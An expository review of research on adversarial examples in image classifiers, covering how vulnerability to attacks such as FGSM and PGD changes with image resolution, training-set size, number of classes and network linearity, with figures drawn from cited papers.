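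The attack was PGD from a random starting point, and it could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one brightness step. Networks trained without adversarial training were more vulnerable to this attack at larger image sizes. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, as the paper's theory predicts for untrained networks. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same at every size.

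The gradient result applies directly to one-step attacks because the predicted rise in loss from FGSM is ε times that ℓ1 norm. When the norm grows in proportion to √d, the predicted rise at a fixed ε is about eight times as large for 256-pixel images as for 32-pixel ones. With the averaging classifier, the predicted rise would not grow with resolution.

It is less certain how closely errors under FGSM would follow the gradient norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared several attacks, including FGSM, on ten networks trained on 32-pixel images. The attacks caused different numbers of errors, but under each one vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at the larger sizes. On the 256-pixel images, the gradient at the original picture was on average only about half as large as the gradients around it, so a linear prediction based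 on it understated how much an iterative attack could raise the loss.

Stronger adversarial training made vulnerability grow more slowly with image size, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy barely fell until the dependence was nearly gone, at a training budget of about 0.0005 in normalised units, or 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

For a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare them to a network that first shrinks the image back to 32×32. The averaging classifier does this too, but the adversarially trained networks had to learn it from attacked examples.

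After about 50 epochs, the gradient norms on training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training, while those on test images rose and remained proportional to √d. The networks had therefore learned to be insensitive to the extra pixels around the pictures they trained on, but not around new pictures.

The length of training also affected vulnerability. For the 256-pixel images, the test loss was lowest after roughly 40 epochs. Further training improved accuracy slightly, but it raised the test loss and made the networks considerably more vulnerable. Experiments with different training lengths could therefore show different effects of image size.

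### Shrunken photographs

Copied pixels add no information, so a network can ignore the differences between them without losing any. With real photographs, ignoring fine detail may discard useful information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore built a set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256×256, merged similar classes into 12 broader ones, and trained networks on the originals and on shrunken versions.

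After ordinary training, vulnerability again grew with image size. But after adversarial training, the networks balanced accuracy and vulnerability better on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training had at best cancelled the effect of the extra pixels. The extra detail in the original photographs, by contrast, improved the networks, so shrinking the photographs first would have been a worse defence than adversarial training at full size.

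*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) describes a smaller test with two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches. Vulnerability rose with the resolution of the photographs, although the estimated number of independent directions in which the images vary stayed almost constant. Because the only two classes are so different, confusion between similar breeds can't explain the result, but it may not hold for harder tasks.

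### 192 networks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They consider digits enlarged by copying too simple to settle the question, so they shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Between the smallest and largest sizes, d rises from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39.

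The experiments used three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the classifier has to identify which generator produced each one.

For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network: MobileNetV3, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Each kind had four versions: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, one with its input compressed as JPEG, and one with noise removed from its input. This makes 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

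The attack was an iterative ℓ2 attack that stops as soon as the network's classification changes. Its steps were tuned to keep the perturbation small, and the MSE needed was recorded for each image. The main measure is the MSE needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly.

For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell about sixfold on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels, about 15-fold on VegSeed, and 22-fold or 23-fold on ResynthDB, for which the paper gives two slightly different values. But the most robust network on VegSeed and ResynthDB was not the same at every size. On ResynthDB, for instance, it was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. Following each network separately gives a much wider range:

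| Fall in MSE from 64 to 400 pixels | Food-30, ordinary | Food-30, adversarial | ResynthDB, ordinary | ResynthDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 28-fold | 14-fold | 92-fold | 342-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 132-fold | 235-fold |
| EfficientNetV2 | 14-fold | 13-fold | 8.4-fold | 23-fold |
| CLIP with small classifier | 6.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 26-fold | 26-fold |

All 16 values fit a pattern of lower MSE at higher resolution, although the MSE stayed level between 256 and 400 pixels for the ordinary MobileNet on ResynthDB. On this evidence, networks trained on larger versions of the same pictures tolerate less change per pixel, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the network.

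The effects are largest on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest this may be because the task relies on weak cues. Shrinking may also change the task. If a generator leaves faint traces in fine detail, reducing a picture from 400 pixels to 64 may remove them. The networks for the two sizes would then have to rely on different features, even though the pictures look alike to a person.

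### The same result in three units

A 20-fold fall in MSE is only a 4.5-fold fall in the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, and the ℓ2 norm can even rise while the MSE falls. On Food-30, this happens with the adversarially trained ResNet-50:

| Image side, Food-30 | MSE for 90% success | RMS change per value | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
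| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

The 400-pixel network is 5.6 times easier to fool than the 64-pixel one by MSE, 2.4 times easier by RMS change, and 2.6 times harder by ℓ2 norm, although all three measures describe the same attacks. RMS change is the most direct of the three for comparing how much the picture changes at each point.

On ResynthDB, the same type of network with the same defence became easier to fool by all three measures:

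| Image side, ResynthDB | MSE for 90% success | RMS change per value | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8/255 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 8.13 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.73/255 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 9.35 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25/255 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12/255 | 0.32 |

If the MSE falls 39-fold, matching the growth in d, the ℓ2 norm stays constant and the change per pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as the gradient growth on enlarged CIFAR-10 would suggest. On Food-30, the MSE fell by less than this for all 16 combinations of network and defence. On ResynthDB, it fell by less for every version of EfficientNet and CLIP, and by more for every version of ResNet-50 and MobileNet except MobileNet with JPEG compression, where the fall was almost exactly 39-fold.

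The smallest of these perturbations may not survive in an ordinary image file, because saving rounds each value to a whole brightness step. If the original picture was already in whole steps, a value must change by at least half a step to affect the rounded result. With an RMS change of 0.12 steps, at most about 6% of the values can change that much, so saving the attacked picture would erase most of the perturbation. An attacker who has to supply an image file could not rely on this attack.

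### Why the 400-pixel networks do worse

The averaging argument shows that these results were not an inevitable consequence of larger images. The 64-pixel ResNet-50 with adversarial training on Food-30 can be used on 256-pixel photographs after each 4×4 block is averaged. If the averaged photographs look enough like the ones it trained on, fooling it on 90% of those it classifies correctly takes an MSE of at least about 3.16 × 10⁻⁴. The network trained at 256 pixels could withstand an MSE of only 8.65 × 10⁻⁵, so averaging would make the classifier about 3.7 times as robust by this measure.

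Lowering the resolution would usually reduce accuracy, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for smaller images usually classified fewer unaltered pictures correctly. At very small perturbation sizes, a high-resolution network could therefore have the higher accuracy under attack, even though an attacker needed less distortion to reach a 90% success rate against it. Their main measure does not reflect this advantage, because it covers only images that each network originally classified correctly.

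Adversarial training may also have favoured the smaller images. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for an ℓ2 attack, no training perturbation could have an ℓ2 norm above 2 at any resolution. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.74/255 at 400. The high-resolution networks would then have trained against a much weaker attack per pixel. This might explain why adversarial training did not remove the effect of image size in these experiments, although it did for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

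This cannot explain the results for ordinary training, where the MSE also fell at least 6.5-fold on Food-30 and ResynthDB. Part of that fall may come from the design of the networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same standard architectures at all sizes, so a filter covers a smaller part of a larger picture. In the networks for enlarged CIFAR-10, the filters grew with the images, yet these networks also became more vulnerable.

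The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224×224 before encoding it, so the encoder's input dimension is always 150,528 and only the number of values that the attacker controls changes. Even so, the MSE on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold with ordinary training. One likely reason is that enlarging a 64-pixel perturbation makes it smooth, so the attacker can't add fine patterns that the encoder might respond to. At 256 or 400 pixels, the attacker can add them. The CLIP results are therefore evidence about the number of values the attacker controls and the detail in the pictures, not about networks with larger inputs.

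The same trend appeared when the attacker had to make the classifier output a particular wrong class. Averaged over target classes, the MSE for 90% success fell from 1.12 × 10⁻³ to 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ on Food-30. At 64 pixels, this was 3.6 times the MSE of an attack that accepted any wrong class, and at 400 pixels it was 2.6 times. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the perturbations at the highest resolution are so small that numerical errors affect these ratios more.

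All these results come from attacks with up to 5,000 steps. They show that smaller perturbations exist on the larger images, but a one-step attack might not find them. Running FGSM on the same 192 networks at a fixed ε would show whether one-step errors rise with resolution too.

### Larger test images for adversarially trained networks

On ImageNet, higher resolution can improve accuracy under attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained several convolutional networks and vision transformers at 224×224 with a budget of 4/255, then tested them on larger and smaller versions of the photographs without further training.

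They expected higher resolution to have two opposing effects. Ordinary ImageNet networks often classify unaltered photographs better at a higher resolution than they trained on, but a larger image also gives the attacker more values to change within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. In a first test at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels, every network had its highest accuracy under attack at 256 or 288 pixels. With AutoAttack at 4/255, choosing the best size for each of eight networks improved accuracy under attack by 0.2 to 2.2 points compared with using 224 pixels.

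For one large network, a version of the convolutional design ConvNeXt, Singh and colleagues also varied the budget:

| ℓ∞ budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
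| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain from larger images comes from better accuracy on unaltered photographs. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack success rate hardly changes as the number of pixel values doubles: it is 26.1% at 224 pixels, 25.5% at 256 and 26.7% at 320. At 8/255, it rises from 59.9% at 224 pixels to 63.9% at 320, and the larger images no longer help. Singh and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns at larger budgets.

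These figures are hard to reconcile with vulnerability that grows like √d. If vulnerability grew that way, a budget of 4/255 at 320 pixels would do as much damage as one of 5.7/255 at 224 pixels. The values for 4/255 and 6/255 suggest that accuracy at 320 pixels would then be about 46%, but it was 56.6%. For this network, adversarial training seems to have removed most of the dependence on image size, at least over this range.

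However, d grows less than threefold from 192 to 320 pixels, compared with 39-fold for Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The other experiments also used a newly trained network for each resolution, whereas Singh and colleagues used the same weights at every size, so their result doesn't show how robust a network would be after adversarial training at 320 pixels.

The effect of resolution also depends on the norm. When Singh and colleagues tested ℓ2 perturbations and raised the budget in proportion to the image's side length, which keeps the change per pixel constant, larger images improved accuracy under attack only slightly.

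## How the number of training images and classes matters

ImageNet has larger images than CIFAR-10, but it also has more training images, more classes and more varied content. More training images usually make adversarially trained classifiers more robust, while more classes make classifiers easier to fool.

### Why robustness can require more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a two-class problem in which one training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. One class has the average image θ and the other has −θ. Each example is its class's average plus independent Gaussian noise on every value:

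x = yθ + σz, with y = +1 or −1

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and its strength is σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, so ‖θ‖₂ = √d. In a large image, the noise in any single value is therefore much stronger than the difference between the classes, so a classifier has to combine many values.

With one labelled example, a learner can use w = yx as a template. To classify a new image, it multiplies the image and the template value by value, adds up the products, and takes the sign of the sum. For a new example of class +1, the class averages contribute about d to this sum. The noise in the template and the noise in the new image are unrelated, so their products mostly cancel, adding a random amount of about σ²√d = c²d. If c is 0.5, the class averages contribute about four times as much as the noise, and the sign is almost always right.

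FGSM, which is exact for a linear classifier, moves each input value by ε against the sign of the matching template entry. This lowers the sum by ε‖w‖₁. The entries are mostly noise with an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, so the sum falls by about 0.8εσd.

Averaging n examples makes the noise in the template √n times smaller. As long as that noise still dominates, keeping the drop below the class signal requires

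0.8εσd / √n < d, or n > 0.64ε²σ²

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the required number of examples grows like ε²√d. The approximate accuracies for c = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, which is a quarter of the typical entry of θ, are:

| Input dimension d | Training examples | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 3,072 | 2 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 150,528 | 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
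| 150,528 | 7 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this problem. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every algorithm has an expected accuracy under attack of about 50% or less, no better than guessing. The attacker uses the training examples to estimate θ, then subtracts the estimate from images of one class and adds it to images of the other. The training examples then give the learner no way to tell the two classes apart. The attack stays within the budget if no entry of the estimate is larger than ε. With few examples the entries are small, but the largest of d random entries grows slowly with d, which is why the bound includes a logarithm.

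The √d growth depends on the assumption that σ grows with d. If the noise per value stayed the same on larger images, 0.64ε²σ² would not grow. The noise must also be independent between values, and enlarging a digit by copying pixels violates this assumption. The theorem therefore applies to problems in which each additional value provides new, noisier evidence, not to every increase in resolution.

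### Experiments with fewer training images

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks against PGD on real images. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with a small gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network learned to classify nearly all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly (the paper calls this figure an error rate, evidently by mistake). The network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, so its low accuracy on attacked test images came from poor generalisation.

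They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house-number dataset, and tested each network with 20-step PGD. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

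Learning to classify MNIST digits robustly takes far fewer images than the √d rule suggests, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has about four times the input dimension of MNIST, so under this rule it should need only about twice as many examples at equal perturbation budgets and comparable noise. The budgets used on CIFAR-10 are usually much smaller, which should more than cancel that difference, yet robustness is much harder to learn on CIFAR-10.

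To explain this, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every value is either −1 or +1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of a digit. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 needs only one, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network significantly reduced the number of training images it needed, but the same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

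Real images are not Gaussian either, and Schmidt and colleagues mention two reasons the lower bound might not apply to photographs. Photographs could have much weaker noise than the model assumes. An algorithm that encodes some prior knowledge about images could also succeed on real image classes while failing for most random choices of θ. Convolutional networks encode a little of this knowledge by applying the same filters across the whole picture.

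The theorem therefore shows that robustness can require more data, but not how many photographs are enough. It also covers only two classes, so it does not show whether the total number of training images matters more than the number per class. This matters for comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has more training images in total but not per class.

### What more images have achieved

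The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way since these experiments. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, it went from 44% to 71% in about six years on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists higher figures for the top models, all tested with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
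|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Bunzel published this comparison in July 2026, but the newest model in the ranking is from 2024. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the difference between the datasets is larger than the gap between 75% and 62%.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic training images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still treat adversarial training on images from a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, as the leading method. They use up to 50 million such images for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet, and report further gains from training the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's.

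In the standard version of this method, the generator learns only from the original dataset, so the synthetic images contain no information from new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then a classifier. If synthetic images help anyway, the earlier networks had not learned all they could from their 50,000 real images. The generator's design may also supply some of the prior knowledge about images that the Gaussian model leaves out.

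Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, at a budget of 8/255. Then they fitted the loss, which combined performance on attacked and unaltered test images, with a formula of the form

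L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images (not the input dimension), and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E. With good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use 100 times as much computation is to make the network about 9 times as large and the training set about 11 times as large. With the poorest images, a larger share of the computation should go into enlarging the network because extra images help less.

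Their largest run used 500 million training samples, with 300 million unique synthetic images, and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% without an attack. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under AutoAttack would level off near 90% with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common at the time.

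Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Their answers suggest that people would average about 90% accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The human figures are probably somewhat too high because they assume that people would correctly classify every image the network got right.

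More data has a weaker effect without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images. Over the whole range, the fitted line falls only from 36% to 23%, and model size may explain part of that drop, since models trained on more images were usually larger. The attacks made visible changes, such as geometric masks and artistic styles, and none used gradients, so the result is weak evidence about FGSM.

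### Variety of content

In the Gaussian model, σ measures how much images of the same class differ from each other. The required number of examples is proportional to σ², so doubling σ quadruples the number of examples needed, even if the number of pixels stays the same. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 classifiers are much easier to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged to nearly the same input dimension. It also means a larger dataset may not make a network more robust if the new images also make the task harder.

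The choice of training images matters too. In Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison, a version of DINOv2, a model trained on a curated collection, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. The models also differ in design and training method, so curation may not be the only reason.

### Why more classes make a classifier easier to fool

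Adding a class can create a decision boundary closer to an image than any existing one. Suppose a photograph of a husky is 0.2 away from the boundary with the malamute, another dog breed, and 1.0 away from the boundary with the nearest class that is not a dog. The minimum distortion that changes the classification is 0.2, but it rises to 1.0 if we merge all the breeds into a single "dog" class.

Merging the output classes of an existing classifier can never make it easier to fool, because any perturbation that changes the merged prediction must also change the original one. A network trained on merged classes from the start may learn different features, so it is not guaranteed to be more robust.

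Top-5 accuracy gives a rough idea of how much similar classes matter on ImageNet. At 4/255, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack towards the least likely class lowered an ordinary Inception v3's top-5 accuracy from 94.0% to 55.6%. The attack's success rate was 41% by top-5 accuracy, compared with 65% by top-1 accuracy. Among images whose top prediction was wrong, 72% still had the true class in the top five before the attack, and 39% did after it.

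The attack therefore pushed the true class further down the classifier's ranking than ordinary mistakes do. But this does not show how many errors were confusions between similar classes. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so the correct breed can drop out of the top five while all five predictions are still dog breeds.

### Changing the number of classes at a fixed image size

The most direct test with FGSM comes from *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which compares nine MNIST classifiers trained on different numbers of digit classes. In one version, each added class came with more training images, so the total grew. In the other, the total stayed at 10,000, so adding classes left fewer images for each. Robustness fell in both versions as the number of classes increased, so neither a smaller total nor fewer images per class can explain both results.

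*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 under several attacks, and attributes it to more complicated decision boundaries. All classes within each dataset have the same image size, so input dimension cannot be the cause.

These experiments count every wrong answer, and a classifier with more classes has more ways to be wrong. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) avoids this problem by counting only mistakes that move an image into or out of a chosen class. The networks had between two and ten outputs, with the remaining classes merged into "other". Reducing the outputs from ten to six made little difference, but networks with four or two were significantly more robust. Since the same kinds of mistakes were counted for every network, training with fewer labels must have changed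 the boundary around the chosen class.

Vulnerability also depends on which classes a dataset contains. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that classes form groups within which attacks easily make a classifier mistake one class for another. It also found that the ranking of classes by robustness is fairly consistent across attacks and defences. Adding a class that belongs to an existing group should therefore reduce robustness more than adding one unlike any other in the dataset.

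The best RobustBench results fit this pattern. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, number of training images and attack budget, and the top model on each uses the same defence, MeanSparse. AutoAttack fools the CIFAR-10 model on 20% of the images it originally classified correctly and the CIFAR-100 model on 40%. However, CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, which probably explains some of the difference.

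### What adversarial training does to accuracy on unaltered images

Adversarial training can also change how well a network classifies unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples lowered a maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.4% to 77.6% for Inception v3 and from 78.7% to 78.1% for a deeper version.

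Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, making it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training images. This raises the training error but narrows the gap between training and test error. On a small dataset, the gap might shrink by two points while the training error rises by one, so the test error falls by one. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so a regulariser could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap, which would increase the test error.

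This explanation may be right for the one-step training they used, but it does not account for the loss of accuracy with stronger adversarial training. Bunzel reports that RobustBench models classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary models of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR datasets are small, so a regulariser should have helped most there. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also fitted nearly all its attacked training images, so a high training error cannot explain its 87% accuracy on unaltered test images.

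Bunzel's averages are approximate because, for about half of the models, no published accuracy exists for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design. In those cases, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network. In every ImageNet comparison, the two networks have the same design.

Accuracy on unaltered images probably fell only slightly on ImageNet because the training was mild. Half the images in each batch were unaltered, the attacked half had a weight of only 0.3 in the loss, and the resulting network had almost no protection against iterative attacks at larger budgets. One-step training can reduce accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 90.8% accuracy on unaltered images after FGSM training at 2/255, 87.9% at 4/255 and 84.9% at 8/255. Bunzel lists 96.0% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.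 At 8/255, the FGSM-trained network also had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

More training data seems to reduce how much accuracy on unaltered images a network loses when it is made robust. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classifies 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87% for the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on the original images alone, but Bartoldson's network is also much larger. On RobustBench, the average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 87.0% for CIFAR-10 models published in 2019 to 91.4% for those from 2024, and from 62.6% to 77.4% on ImageNet. The top CIFAR-10 model for the weaker attack budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 norm reaches 95.5% on unaltered images, about the same as the related ordinary network that Bunzel compares it with.

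## The argument from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Researchers had first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with small regions of misclassified inputs around every image.

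A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each pixel value, and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Near any given image, the classifier's output is almost a linear function of the pixel values.
2. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, however many there are.
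3. The average size m of the weights does not shrink as the input dimension d grows.
4. The attacker can therefore shift the output by εmd, which grows in proportion to d.

FGSM matches the signs of the weights, so it shifts a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, or εmd, where m is the mean absolute weight and d is the input dimension. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.25 for an MNIST image (d = 784), 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 47 for an ImageNet image (d = 150,528), although each pixel changes by the same small amount.

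### Logistic regression

Since FGSM is exact for logistic regression, an attack can succeed only when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the size of the score, which gives the minimum ℓ∞ distortion directly:

smallest ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

If an image has a score of 6 and ‖w‖₁ is 40, the smallest successful ε is 0.15. At ε = 0.25, the score falls by 10 and ends at −4.

A one-step attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. No other perturbation within that limit could cause more errors, so the classifier's true robust accuracy at this ε is 1%. A model this simple has no irregular pockets, so adversarial examples can occur without them. However, a perturbation this large is easy to see.

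The result also depends on the training method. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment using the average 3 minus the average 7 as the initial weights and adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights). FGSM at the same budget caused an error of 59%, while the error on unaltered digits rose to 4%. Training from random weights with a strong penalty on ‖w‖₁ reduced the FGSM error to 43%, again with about 4% error on unaltered digits.

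Both classifiers are linear and both have 784 inputs, so neither property explains the difference. Part of the difference probably comes from the image border, which is black in nearly every digit. Weights there hardly affect the score of a real digit, but they add to ‖w‖₁ and so let an attacker change the score more. Galloway and colleagues suggest cropping the images more tightly or allowing weights of exactly zero.

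### Weights shrink on larger inputs

The premise that m stays the same is usually false. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, networks normally start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the outputs on the same scale. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√d, and the shift grows like √d instead of d. In the classifier that averages blocks of copied pixels, the weights shrink like 1/d and the shift does not grow at all. Starting from m = 0.01 on MNIST, the shifts at ε = 8/255 are:

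| Input dimension d | m stays at 0.01 | m shrinks like 1/√d | m shrinks like 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 3.4 | 0.25 |

Training can change how the weights scale. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) found that adding input features to linear regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, can make them either more robust or more fragile. Under some conditions, the norm of the weight vector keeps growing, so the error under attack grows without limit while the ordinary test error goes to zero.

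A larger shift makes a classifier more vulnerable only if it grows relative to the score that the attacker has to overcome. Doubling every score doubles both the shift and that score, so the minimum distortion stays the same.

### The score may grow as fast as the shift

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) give as their main objection to the linearity argument that w·x grows in proportion to d, just as w·δ does, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as d grows. They conclude that the ratio between the two stays constant, so larger images are no easier to attack.

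To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 by interpolation and added a little random noise to every pixel at both sizes. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide gap between the classes, on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered digits. The attack was a step along the weight vector, long enough to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits:

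| Image size | d | ℓ2 norm of the perturbation | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 4.6 | 0.164 |
| 200×200 | 40,000 | 31 | 0.155 |

The number of pixels grew 51-fold, but the change needed per pixel fell by only about 6%. If m stayed constant, the shift would be much larger on the larger digits, but it would not help an attacker if the score had grown with it.

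Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and give all the pixels on the right about the same weight. Moving an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. High dimension and linearity are therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had said.

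The objection holds only if the score grows in proportion to d, which requires the weights to align with the image. Suppose every pixel is 0.5 above or below mid-grey and every weight has size m. If each weight has the same sign as its pixel, the score is 0.5md, and at ε = 8/255 the shift is only 6% of the score for any d. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms in w·x cancel and the score is typically about 0.5m√d. The shift is then 1.8 times the score on MNIST, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 24 times on ImageNet, and a shift larger than the score can change the answer.

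Untrained networks resemble the case with unrelated signs, even when they are not linear. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the output of such a network typically stays near 1 for inputs of length √d, yet one step of length about 1 along the gradient changes its sign. As a fraction of the input's length, that step shrinks like 1/√d, from about 3.6% for an MNIST digit to 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of activation functions. The disturbance can therefore outgrow the signal in nonlinear networks, but both theorems apply only to random weights.

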